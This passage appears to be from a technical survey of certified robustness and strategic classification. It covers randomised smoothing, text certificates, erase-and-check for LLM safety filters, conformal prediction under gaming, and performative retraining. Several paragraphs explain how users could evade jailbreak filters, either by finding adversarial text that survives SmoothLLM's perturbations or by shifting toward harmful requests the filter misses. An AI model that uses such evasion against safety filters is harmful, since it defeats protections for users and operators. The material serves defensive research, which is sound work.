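Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the initial fit and using the later samples only to estimate how many people will respond. For the German group, their formula puts the population's response rate below 3.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They narrow the estimate by pooling several rounds as if they were independent, although the same people appear in every round. The estimate also requires people outside the sample to respond at the same rate as those in it, so it still relies on an i.i.d. assumption, now about people's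 responses.

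## Certified robustness and the limits of a fixed threat set

A robustness certificate covers every change to one input up to a stated size, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many people will respond to a model. The changes it covers make up its *threat set*. For an image, the threat set usually contains every image within some distance of the original. This distance is called the *certified radius*, and it is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

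### How noise produces a radius

Cohen and colleagues obtained their ImageNet certificates by *randomised smoothing*, which turns an existing classifier into a steadier one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

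A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the new cloud overlaps most of the old one. The majority answer therefore can't change abruptly, however erratic the original classifier is.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a noisy copy gets the answer A with probability at least p. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority answer remains A after any change shorter than

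R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The proof finds the classifier that a given change would hurt most. One per cent of the noisy copies get the answer B, and the change does the most damage if all of these lie in the direction of the change, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. To cut off exactly 1 per cent of the cloud, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original input, a distance of 1.16. After a move of length t towards the boundary, the share of copies that get the answer A is

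Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. The share is 91 per cent after a move of 0.5, 63 per cent after a move of 1, and 50 per cent at 1.16, where A loses its majority. Any other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because for every longer change some classifier with the same p would switch its answer.

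The operator has to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority answer and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on its probability, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1 per cent per photograph. The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If 10,000 copies all get the same answer, the bound for a test without failures gives a p of at least 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, so the certified R can't exceed about 3.2σ.

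### Certified accuracy on images

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. It depends heavily on the noise level, σ, because more noise allows larger radii but also obscures more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports ImageNet results for one classifier at two noise levels. With σ at 0.5, certified accuracy was 64.4 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and zero at a radius of 2.0, which is beyond the cap. With σ at 1.0, it was 47.8 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 24.0 per cent at 2.0.

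Sun and colleagues therefore train a second model to choose the noise level for each image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy up to a radius of 1.5, but none at 2.0. The table compares these two results with the original 2019 results, for which Cohen and colleagues picked the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | 2019, best noise level per radius | 2025, noise level chosen per image | 2025, *Robustifying* method |
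|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 60.6% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 48.0% | 64% |
| 1.5 | – | 33.6% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 17.0% | 0% |

Other methods analyse a network's internal calculations instead of adding noise. They need only one run of the model per image but certify less. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), the best of these methods had a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of only 0.14. Smoothing reached 56.1 per cent at that radius with an older type of network, but took 2,000 runs per image.

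### Certificates for text and language models

Certificates for text usually count edits. The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths a text classifier by deleting tokens at random, and derives certificates that cover all three kinds of edit. The certificate in *CluCERT* (2025) counts only replaced tokens, so a single inserted word falls outside its threat set.

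Certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of edits grows. For a model that sorts news articles into four topics, Zargarbashi and colleagues report 84.7 per cent with one inserted token, 60.3 per cent with three and 14.5 per cent with five. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute a certificate in a single run of the model. On the same dataset, they report certified accuracy of 38.8 per cent at an edit distance of 1 and 13.9 per cent at 2.

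In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) developed *erase-and-check*, a way to certify that a safety filter will catch harmful requests even when someone adds tokens to them. In its simplest form, the procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If someone adds up to d tokens of any kind to the end of a prompt that the filter would have flagged, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the procedure must reject it.

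With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues detected 92 per cent of 520 harmful prompts. By the argument above, adding up to d tokens to the end of the prompts cannot lower that rate. But a larger d requires more checks, and each check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. When the procedure removed up to 20 tokens, it still accepted 97 per cent of harmless prompts. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions to check grows much faster. Even with a smaller and quicker filter, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for six.

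### What users gain from knowing the model

Erase-and-check and randomised smoothing both work against a user who knows the model completely, because their proofs cover every change in the threat set, however the user finds it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) makes this point about a smoothed system that recognises known images. The user also can't tailor an input to the smoothing noise, as long as the operator draws new noise after receiving each input. Defences without certificates have often failed against attacks designed specifically for them.

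Some certificates depend on how attackers behave. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyses SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a language model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that an attacker's added text rarely works once at least k of its characters have changed. That may be true of the attacks people use today, but an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for text that survives such changes. If they found it, the certificate would fail even for prompts it was supposed to cover.

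Certified accuracy has a different weakness, because it is an average over the test inputs. In the Llama 2 experiment, the filter missed 8 per cent of the harmful prompts, and erase-and-check gives no guarantee for those. If users notice which kinds of request get through, and these kinds grow from 8 to 40 per cent of harmful requests, the detection rate falls from 92 to 60 per cent, even though nobody has added a token and every individual certificate is still true. Kumar and colleagues state their theorem for prompts from a given distribution, but users can change that distribution.

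Zargarbashi and colleagues accept more of this weakness to save computing time. They replace most of the noisy runs with a quick check, which they calibrate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs. On average, at most 5 per cent of future inputs will pass the check despite tampering that changed the answer. At a radius of 0.14, this took 51 runs per image instead of 2,000. However, the guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs before any tampering. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that an attacker must therefore not control the distribution of those original inputs, and that the error rate can exceed 5 per cent in rare classes. An operator who uses the quick check alone gives up the guarantee for each input, which held regardless of who submitted which inputs.

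### Changes outside the threat set

A certificate is useful against adaptation only if its threat set contains the changes that users make. Even a barely visible change to a photograph can fall outside it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Raising each of them by 1 per cent of its range makes the picture slightly brighter. It also moves the picture a distance of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is more than three times the radius of 1.16 in the earlier example. The classifier may well classify the brighter picture correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual threat sets are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an image.

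Rewording causes a similar problem for text. A customer might write "Please cancel my order" or "I no longer want what I bought yesterday" to a shop's chatbot. They ask for nearly the same thing but share no words, so the edit distance between them is 8 if every word is one token. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers certification against random changes to a prompt. But users don't reword at random, and someone whose first attempt fails will keep whichever version works.

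Some certificates use a distance that has little to do with what users can change. A language model converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a detector of toxic prompts against changes to these numbers within a small radius. But users type tokens and can't adjust the numbers directly. Replacing one token with another may move the embedding outside the radius, so a correct certificate can still cover no prompt except the one it was computed for. Huang and colleagues say that certificates of this kind typically fail to cover edits of any size.

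The position of the threat set matters as well as its size, because the operator computes a certificate around the input it receives. If the user has moved the input by less than the certified radius, the original input is inside the threat set and would have got the same answer. If the user has moved it further, the certificate may protect the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate does not show whether someone has already altered the input. If an applicant who owed $3,000 on her card has just cleared it with borrowed money, the lender's $200 certificate covers only balances below $200.

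### When the right answer changes inside the threat set

Certified stability is desirable only where the correct answer stays the same. "Please don't cancel my order" is one insertion away from "Please cancel my order", while the reworded request was eight edits away. A chatbot certified to respond the same way after any single edit would have to treat the two quoted sentences alike, and would therefore misunderstand one of them.

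*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested how six leading models of the time handled small edits to programming tasks. Swapping one word or unit could change what the program was supposed to do, yet fewer than half of the models adapted. A test that counted unchanged answers as robust would have given higher scores to the models that failed to adapt.

Separating edits by meaning avoids this, but makes the threat set much smaller. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses two lists of edits for each text. The first contains edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typing errors, and the second contains edits that change it, such as negations and different quantities. The certificate confirms that every edit on the first list moves the text's embedding less than any edit on the second. It doesn't cover edits on neither list, so someone has to anticipate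 what users will write.

The lender's correct decision changes when an applicant's finances improve. A certificate for changes of up to $3,000 in card balance guarantees that a refusal stands whether the applicant borrows that amount for a week or saves it over six months and becomes a good risk. A larger certified radius makes gaming harder but also makes genuine improvement less rewarding.

### Comparing the radius with the cost of moving

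When the correct answer stays the same, the lender can compare the certified radius with how far users would find it worth moving. Suppose a changed decision is worth 1 to a user and each unit of distance costs 1. Nobody who weighs costs against benefits will move further than 1, so a certified radius of 1.16 covers every change worth making. If the cost falls to 0.5 per unit, users will move up to 2, and the certificate is no longer enough, even though the model and the radius haven't changed.

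The lender's approval threshold of 60 is simple enough that the certified radius of a refusal can be calculated without noise. It is the number of points by which the applicant fell short. When a loan was worth $500 and a point cost $50, applicants were willing to move up to 10 points. Of the 400 refused applicants, the 300 who scored below 50 had radii of more than 10, so their refusals would stand. The other 100 had radii of 10 or less, and they moved. Approvals don't need certifying, because approved applicants have no reason to lower their scores. Kumar and colleagues likewise certify only harmful prompts, because users are unlikely to disguise a safe request as a harmful one.

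The comparison uses an upper limit on what a change is worth to people relative to its cost, instead of a prediction of how they will behave. The lender can investigate that limit before release, but it may not hold afterward. If a company starts selling help with raising scores and the cost drops to $25 a point, applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points, and only refusals at scores below 40 will be safe.

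With several features, the distance must also reflect how much harder some are to change than others. In the Kenyan phone experiment, changing a behaviour by d actions cost ½ · c · d² cents, where c was 0.035 for texts sent but 3.5 for the most texts received in one day. To gain $1, a participant would send up to about 76 extra texts but raise the daily maximum by only about 7.6. A threat set that allowed changes of up to 10 in either number would be larger than needed for the daily maximum but far too small for texts sent.

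One remedy is to multiply each feature by √(c/2) before measuring distance. If the costs of different behaviours add up, the squared length of a change then equals its cost in cents, and every change worth making for $1 lies within a distance of 10. To certify that radius when p is 0.99, σ must be about 4.3 on the new scale. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 32 texts in the number sent, but only about 3 in the daily maximum, so the classifier loses most of the information in the feature that is easiest to game. The lender must also base c on the people who find gaming easiest, because an average cost would leave some of their changes outside the threat set.

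Even published comparisons can use different distance measures for attacks and certificates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a smoothed detector against attacks that change each feature by at most 0.05 or 0.15, and compares the results with certified accuracy for Euclidean distance. Changing four features by 0.15 each moves the input a Euclidean distance of 0.3, so an attack can stay within the per-feature limit and still leave a certified region with a radius of 0.15.

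Rescaling is harder for text because the number of edits is a poor measure of a user's effort. The customer who rewrote the request to the chatbot made eight edits in a few seconds, but the news classifier's certified accuracy had already fallen to 14.5 per cent at five inserted tokens.

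## Building a model of users' responses into the guarantee

A lender that knows how far applicants will go to change a decision can work out the most damaging change each applicant in its old records could have made, then set its threshold as if every applicant had made that change. Csillag and colleagues do this for conformal prediction, and related theory addresses how many records a lender needs to train a model that allows for such changes. Both replace the assumption that users won't respond with an assumption about which responses are possible.

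### Calibrating on the worst case

The method changes one step of ordinary conformal prediction:

1. The lender lists the responses that it considers possible, including no response at all.
2. For each calibration record, it applies every response on the list to the applicant's features, keeps the true outcome as it was, and records the highest nonconformity score that results.
3. It sorts these worst-case scores and picks the threshold in the usual way.
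4. When a new applicant arrives, it scores the application that she actually submits.

The proof applies the same argument about ranks as before, this time to worst-case scores. An applicant's worst-case score depends only on her original record, the one she would have had if the rule did not exist. The new applicant's original record is exchangeable with the calibration records, although the lender may never see it. At a 90 per cent target, her worst-case score therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the threshold. Her actual score can't be higher than her worst-case score, provided that her response is on the list.

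In the lender's approval rule, the 951st smallest number was the threshold of 60. Suppose no applicant will raise her score by more than 10 points, whatever the threshold. The worst-case number for each defaulter is then 10 points higher, the number for each applicant who repaid is still zero, and the 951st smallest becomes 70, the same threshold that offset gaming in the earlier example. This threshold keeps the failure rate at 4.9 per cent but leaves applicants who started between 60 and 70 worse off.

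The list can differ between applicants, as long as each person's original record determines it. For example, someone with no card debt gains nothing by clearing her card, so the lender would add nothing to her score for that response. Csillag and colleagues also calibrate groups separately, but this fails, as with ordinary calibration, if people can choose which group they appear to belong to.

### Tests with simulated users

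Csillag and colleagues tested the method on nine public datasets with a target of 90 per cent. They simulated every response by searching for changes to each record that would make an unwanted prediction less likely, such as changes that lower the predicted probability that a message is spam. The table gives four of the results. Its last column is for a model that they had retrained ten times on simulated responses.

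| Prediction | Ordinary coverage | Worst-case method | Answers added per set | Answers added, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message is spam | 15% | 91% | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Student drops out | 57% | 90% | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| Card holder defaults | 77% | 90% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Income exceeds $50,000 | 37% | 89% | 1.65 | 0.99 |

The larger sets can be close to useless. The income question has only two possible answers, so if the method added 1.65 answers per set, the new sets contained at least 1.65 on average, and at least 65 per cent of them contained both answers and ruled nothing out. For a model that predicts how often people will share a news article, the method raised coverage from 6 to 90 per cent by widening the average interval by about 131,000 shares. Retraining reduced the added size on most datasets, because a more robust model has worst-case scores closer to its ordinary ones.

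The ordinary coverage figures are pessimistic for two reasons. Csillag and colleagues count a case as covered only if the set contains the true answer under every simulated response, but a real person gives only one. The simulated users also consult the model's exact probabilities, which few real users could do. In the Kenyan phone study, the simulated damage was far greater than the damage researchers measured in the field.

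The worst-case method fell short of 90 per cent when the spammers were simulated differently, covering 87 per cent with a margin of error of 2 points. This is consistent with the theorem, because its 90 per cent is an average over calibration sets. Another version of the theorem applies to a single calibration set. If the records are i.i.d., a threshold set from 1,000 of them gives coverage at most 3.9 points below the target, with 95 per cent confidence.

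### Users who try harder than expected

The guarantee covers only the responses on the list. Csillag and colleagues tested this by simulating effort as a number of steps. At each step, a user tries two small random changes and keeps the better one. Coverage stayed at or above the target when users took fewer steps than the calibration allowed for, and generally fell below it when they took more. The exception was when the calibration already allowed for many steps, because further effort then gained users little.

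For responses that are not on the list, the paper has a bound:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − T.

Here T measures how far the real response is from the closest one on the list. It is the total variation distance between the two distributions of changed features, computed for each set of original features and then averaged over applicants.

This bound is often uninformative. Suppose the lender assumes that a certain kind of applicant will raise her score by exactly 10 points, and she raises it by 10.01. The assumed and actual outcomes never match, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows coverage of zero. If the assumed and actual rises both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, and their averages differ by one point, the distance is only 0.13 and coverage is at least 77 per cent. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend building some randomness into the assumed responses. This helps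 only if real responses are random too, because when every applicant with the same record makes exactly the same change, the distance from any continuous distribution of assumed changes is still 1.

A lender can often avoid the problem by listing a range of responses instead of specific ones. If the list contains every rise of up to 10 points, the original guarantee applies whether an applicant's actual rise is 9 points or 9.01.

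### Two premises behind the method

Csillag and colleagues let the assumed responses depend on the model but not on the threshold, which applicants usually care about most. Suppose scores are whole numbers and the lender approves everyone above 60. The lender assumes that the hundred applicants between 51 and 60 will all move to 61, which is the best response to that rule. When it recalibrates on the simulated records, the 951st smallest number is 61, so it releases a rule that approves everyone above 61. Applicants respond to the released rule by aiming for 62. If there are ten applicants at each score and 30 per cent of them default, 90 of the hundred still get through and 27 of those default. The failure rate is 7.6 per cent.

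The paper's remedy is to list the responses to every threshold the lender might choose. In this example, those responses together make up all rises of up to 10 points, and calibration gives a threshold of 70. A lender can therefore satisfy the premise, but doing so requires a longer list and a more cautious threshold.

The method also assumes that outcomes stay fixed, and a longer list does not remove that assumption. If approval strains borrowers' finances, as in the earlier example where about 28 more defaulted, the failure rate at a threshold of 70 is 7.7 per cent even though nobody moved further than the lender expected. Csillag and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and leave changing outcomes to later work. When outcomes change for the better, the method is too strict. An applicant who raises her score from 55 to 65 by saving money may be as reliable as someone who started at 65,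 but the lender refuses her because it has assumed that every rise is gaming.

The proof also requires the new applicant's original record to resemble the old ones. If quick approvals attract more first-time borrowers, the original records come from a different population. Listing changes to existing applicants' features cannot account for people who would not otherwise have applied.

### How many records training requires

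Worst-case calibration takes the model as given. A lender could also anticipate responses during training, by simulating each training applicant's best response to every candidate model and choosing the model that makes the fewest errors once applicants have responded. To know how well this training error predicts the error on new applicants, the lender needs a version of the VC dimension that accounts for these responses.

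*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* defines the *strategic VC dimension* as the size of the largest group of people on whom the class can produce every pattern of approvals and refusals after each person has made a best response. If this dimension is d, then a number of records proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's error after responses is then within ε of the lowest that any model in the class could achieve. The records must predate any response, and the lender must know what each change costs and how much each person in the training data wants to be approved.

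For rules that compare a weighted sum of k features with a threshold, the strategic VC dimension is at most k + 1, provided that a given change costs everyone the same and that the cost is a norm, such as ordinary distance. With the lender's four features, the limit is 5, the same as when applicants don't respond to the rule. It holds even if some people want approval much more than others. If applicants can change one feature for free, the dimension falls to 4, since that feature no longer helps tell them apart.

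If the cost of a given change differs from person to person, the dimension can be infinite, even with only two features. The proof places a point on a circle for every possible pattern of approvals among n people. Each person's costs are set so that she can reach only the points for patterns in which she is approved. A straight line that separates one point from the rest then approves exactly the people who can reach that point, so straight lines can produce every pattern, however large n is.

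This construction requires people to differ in which changes are easy for them. A person who finds every change half as costly as her neighbour does behaves just like someone who has the neighbour's costs but wants approval twice as much, and the limit of k + 1 already allows for that. The Kenyan researchers estimated differences in gaming ability of this uniform kind, which would not make the dimension infinite. To use the result, though, a lender would still have to know each training applicant's gaming ability.

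The theory also covers the adversarial users that certified robustness protects against. If every person wants the opposite of the correct decision and can move up to a fixed distance to get it, the strategic VC dimension equals the *adversarial VC dimension*, which researchers had already developed for such attacks. Ordinary applicants are less hostile, since reliable borrowers don't try to look unreliable, but this doesn't always make learning easier. When people differ in how much they want a decision, the paper constructs classes whose ordinary and adversarial dimensions are both 1 but whose strategic dimension is arbitrarily large.

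Finding the best model can be hard even with enough records. For weighted sums, finding a rule that makes no errors on the training records is already *NP-hard* when preferences are arbitrary, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The problem becomes tractable if costs are the same for everyone and every person who should be refused wants approval at least as much as every person who should be approved. A lender might meet the second condition if unreliable borrowers are also the most desperate for credit.

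### How a simple problem can become unlearnable

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) proves that users' responses can make learning much harder even when the class of rules is simple and everyone can move only a short distance. In its example, the rules classify people by a single number and have VC dimension 1, and everyone can move by the same amount. After people respond, the VC dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough to learn the best rule.

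A small example shows how this happens. Suppose three people are at 1.333, 2.333 and 3.333, and each can move by up to a third. Each subset of the three has its own rule, which approves only a few isolated numbers. The rule for persons 1 and 3 approves just 1.101 and 3.101, where the digits after the decimal point encode the subset. Persons 1 and 3 can each reach an approved number, but person 2 cannot. There are eight subsets, so after people move, the class can produce all eight patterns of approval. Before they move, the class is very limited, because no two rules approve the same number. The same construction works for any number of people.

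No lender would approve applicants only if they scored exactly 1.101 or 3.101, and Filmus and colleagues show that excluding such artificial rules restores learnability. It is enough that a fixed formula describes the class of rules and another describes who can move where, using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Weighted sums, decision trees and neural networks with common designs all qualify, as do the usual measures of distance. Formulas that oscillate forever, like a sine wave, do not. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of records grows roughly in proportion to

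(k/ε) · ln(1/ε),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters in the rule. The general theorem leaves one constant unspecified, so a lender can't use it to calculate how many records it needs. For formulas with only polynomials, the paper gives limits without such a constant.

The result also softens the earlier warning about costs that differ between people. In one of the paper's examples, each person has two features, and the second represents resources that determine how far she can move. The class of straight-line rules is still learnable because one formula relates each person's features to how far she can move. The problem arises only when no such formula describes how people's abilities differ.

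Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) get a similar assurance in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* by counting users' alternatives instead of restricting formulas. If the ordinary VC dimension is d and nobody can switch to more than k other sets of features, the VC dimension after users respond is at most about d · log(kd). An applicant who can reduce her reported card balance by any whole number of dollars up to $3,000 has 3,000 alternatives, but they have little effect on the bound because it grows only with the logarithm of k. Without some limit on k, even very simple classes can become unlearnable.

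The same paper bounds the damage from a wrong list of alternatives:

true error ≤ error under the assumed list + share of people whose alternatives differ from it.

If a lender calculates an error of 5 per cent and its list is wrong for 8 per cent of applicants, the true error is at most 13 per cent. Even a small difference counts as wrong, so the bound can be as loose as the one for misspecified responses in conformal prediction.

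A lender could try to learn which alternatives applicants have by watching their behaviour, but the experiment would be peculiar. In Cohen and colleagues' method, the lender sees each applicant's original form, announces a rule that approves every possible form except that one, and notes which alternative she picks. The lender must also start with a collection of candidate lists of alternatives that includes the correct one. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023), in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, study users whose options are personal and hidden. Suppose each person can change her features in any direction, up to her own unknown limit, and the lender sees her original features before choosing a rule and her changed features afterward. The number of mistakes the lender makes while learning then need grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules,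 which is about 10 for 1,000 candidates. If people's options can have any shape, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

### When users really improve

The training results so far all assume gaming. If people improve instead, the correct decision depends on the features they end up with, which changes how much each error matters. A lender does less harm by refusing a reliable applicant if she can improve a little further and get the loan. It does more harm by mistakenly approving a risky kind of applicant, because other people will work towards becoming that kind.

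Suppose everyone who scores 60 or more repays, everyone else defaults, and applicants can raise their scores by up to 10 points. If every rise is gaming, the only threshold that makes no errors is 70. If every rise is a real improvement, any threshold from 60 to 70 works, because everyone the lender approves is reliable by the time of approval, and everyone who was reliable from the start can reach the threshold. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of example to show that a lender can reach an error of exactly zero from a limited sample, which ordinary learning can do only for trivial problems. Its definition of error leaves out the effort that reliable applicants may have to make and the people who could have become reliable but stay below the threshold.

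A threshold of 70 is correct in both cases, so in this simple setting a lender that can't tell gaming from improvement can still avoid bad loans. But it also refuses people who start at 55 and really improve to 65.

Improvement needs its own theory because neither the ordinary nor the strategic VC dimension determines whether learning is possible. Attias and colleagues give an example in which applicants have scores between 0 and 1, and those from 0.25 to 0.75 are qualified except at one unknown score. Applicants within that range cannot change their scores, while everyone else can move to any score. The training data will almost certainly not reveal the exception. A lender that approves most of the range is therefore likely to approve the exception too, and in the worst case everyone from outside the range moves to that score and is still unqualified. A lender that approves little of the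 range refuses many qualified applicants who cannot move. Either way, the expected error is at least 25 per cent, although the class of rules has a low VC dimension. Learning also fails in a variant of the example where the strategic VC dimension is small too.

Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, show exactly when learning is possible if the lender must choose a rule from the class and knows nothing in advance about how people can improve. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and for any training data that include at least one unqualified person, one of the rules that fit the data must be the most cautious, meaning that it approves only people whom every other fitting rule would also approve. Thresholds meet this condition because the lender can place the threshold at the lowest score of anyone known to be qualified. Weighted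 sums of two or more features do not, because two lines with different slopes can both fit the data while each approves someone the other refuses.

Weighted sums fail in the worst case over every possible kind of improvement, but stronger assumptions avoid this failure. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that a person who changes her features takes on the success rate that people with those features had before release. They also assume that higher values of each feature never lower that rate, and that the cost of raising a feature is proportional to the increase. The number of records required then grows only in proportion to the number of features. With a single feature, the best threshold lies between the one chosen by ignoring responses and the one chosen by treating them all as gaming.

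Their central assumption fails when applicants pay off their cards with borrowed money. An applicant who did this with a relative's money has the features of a careful borrower but not a careful borrower's repayment rate. The lender must also know the repayment rate for each set of features or estimate it from old records, and the estimate may be poor for combinations that were rare before applicants had a reason to seek them.

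In experiments on three real datasets and one artificial one, Attias and colleagues trained models with different penalties for wrongly approving someone. The more cautious models, trained with higher penalties, often made more errors at first, but their error rates fell sharply as simulated users improved, in some cases to zero. The simulations assumed that users genuinely improved, so the results support using cautious models only where that is true.

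### Guarding against every distribution within a distance

A lender that does not trust any model of how its applicants respond can ask for a *distributionally robust* guarantee, which holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The guarantee does not depend on which applicants change or why, so it covers recessions and new kinds of applicant as well as gaming, as long as the total change stays within that distance. If the distance takes outcomes into account, the guarantee also covers changes in repayment.

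With total variation distance, the guarantee amounts to the margin on the coverage target described earlier. The Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far scores move. Suppose that the nonconformity scores of true answers move by at most w on average. No more than a share w/t of them can then rise by more than t, since otherwise the average movement would exceed w. If q is a threshold chosen on the old data, it follows that

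share of new scores above q + t ≤ share of old scores above q + w/t.

In the lender's approval rule, 30 defaulters per 1,000 raised their scores by about 5 points each, an average movement of 0.15 points over all 1,000 records. If the lender sets t at 10, then w/t is 1.5 per cent. To promise a failure rate of 5 per cent, it must aim for 3.5 per cent on the old records, so it takes the 966th smallest number instead of the 951st and then adds 10 points. The worst-case method also added 10 points but started from the 951st number. It could do so because it assumed more. The list of responses ruled out any rise of more than 10 points, whereas an average movement of 0.15 allows for a few people moving very far.

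The lender still has to estimate the distance. If it derives the distance from applicants' incentives, it needs the model of their behaviour that it wanted to avoid. If it measures the distance after releasing an earlier rule, it must assume that people will respond no more strongly to the next one.

The lender can also combine the two approaches. Suppose it is confident that at least 98 per cent of applicants will not raise their scores by more than 10 points, but has no idea what the rest will do. It can add 10 points to each defaulter's number and calibrate for a failure rate of 3 per cent instead of 5, leaving 2 per cent for people who go further. The failure rate then stays within 5 per cent even if all of those people default, provided that the original population and everyone else's outcomes have not changed. To check the 98 per cent figure, the lender could run a trial like the Kenyan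 one, paying volunteers different amounts to raise their scores and recording how many raise them by more than 10 points.

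## Retraining to a stable point and recalibrating there

A lender that can't predict how applicants will respond can release a model, wait for the response, and fit the next model to the new records. If successive models settle at a stable point, where the model fits the data its own release produces, the lender can calibrate there and has no reason to retrain. Whether the models settle depends on how strongly applicants respond.

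### When retraining converges

Suppose a model predicts the same number, θ, for everyone, and publishing θ influences the outcome. Outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 2 + 0.5θ and standard deviation 1. Before release, outcomes average 2, as if θ were 0. The organisation publishes 2, and the average rises to 3. It retrains and publishes 3, and the average rises to 3.5. With repeated retraining, the predictions approach 4, where retraining no longer changes the model because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

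In each round the organisation also publishes an interval of 1.645 on either side of its prediction. This would cover 90 per cent of the outcomes it has just fitted, but the outcomes move once people see the new prediction:

| Published prediction | Average outcome after release | Coverage of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 74% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 86% |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 89% |
| 4 | 4 | 90% |

Each round halves the distance to 4 because the slope is 0.5. With a slope of 0.9, the stable point is 20, and each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance. With a slope of 1.5, the stable point is −4, but retraining gives 2, 5, 9.5 and so on, moving further from it each round.

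Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem has three conditions. The data must have sensitivity L, measured in Wasserstein distance. The loss must be strongly convex, so that its curvature in the model's parameters is at least some γ above zero. It must also be smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most β when the parameters or a record change by one unit. The argument then runs as follows:

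1. Two models that are a distance d apart produce data distributions at most L · d apart.
2. The gradient of the average loss therefore differs by at most β · L · d between the two distributions.
3. Since the curvature is at least γ, the best-fitting models for the two distributions are at most (Lβ/γ) · d apart.

Each round of retraining thus multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most Lβ/γ. If L is below γ/β, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a unique stable point. For the squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is L < 1, as in the example.

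Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one condition is missing. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1, its loss is θ times the outcome, and publishing θ makes the outcome 0.01θ. After a positive θ the outcome is positive, so the best fit is −1. The outcome then becomes negative, so the best fit is 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, however weakly the outcome responds to θ, because the loss has no curvature. A lender's count of wrong decisions is also a loss that is neither smooth nor strongly convex, and Jagadeesan and colleagues found that with such a loss there may be no stable threshold.

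The loss of a neural network is usually not strongly convex. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (Li and Wai, 2024) proves a weaker result for models updated in small steps. Such a model approaches a point where the average gradient is small on the data it produces. The remaining gradient grows with the sensitivity and with the noise in each step. Small adjustments would help little at that point, but a much better model might still exist.

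*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the slope in the example were −1.5, ordinary retraining would give 2, −1, 3.5, −3.25 and ever larger swings. Fitting each new prediction to an equal mix of the last two rounds gives 2, 0.5, 0.13, 1.53, 0.76 and eventually settles at the stable point, 0.8. The same mix doesn't converge with a slope of +1.5, because the predictions keep moving in one direction instead of overshooting.

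With a limited number of records per round, retraining can only get close to a stable point. The number of records that Perdomo and colleagues require grows quickly with the number of entries in each record. If each record has m entries, halving the final distance from the stable point takes about 2ᵐ times as many records per round. For the lender's four features and one outcome, that is 32 times as many.

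### Coverage near a stable point

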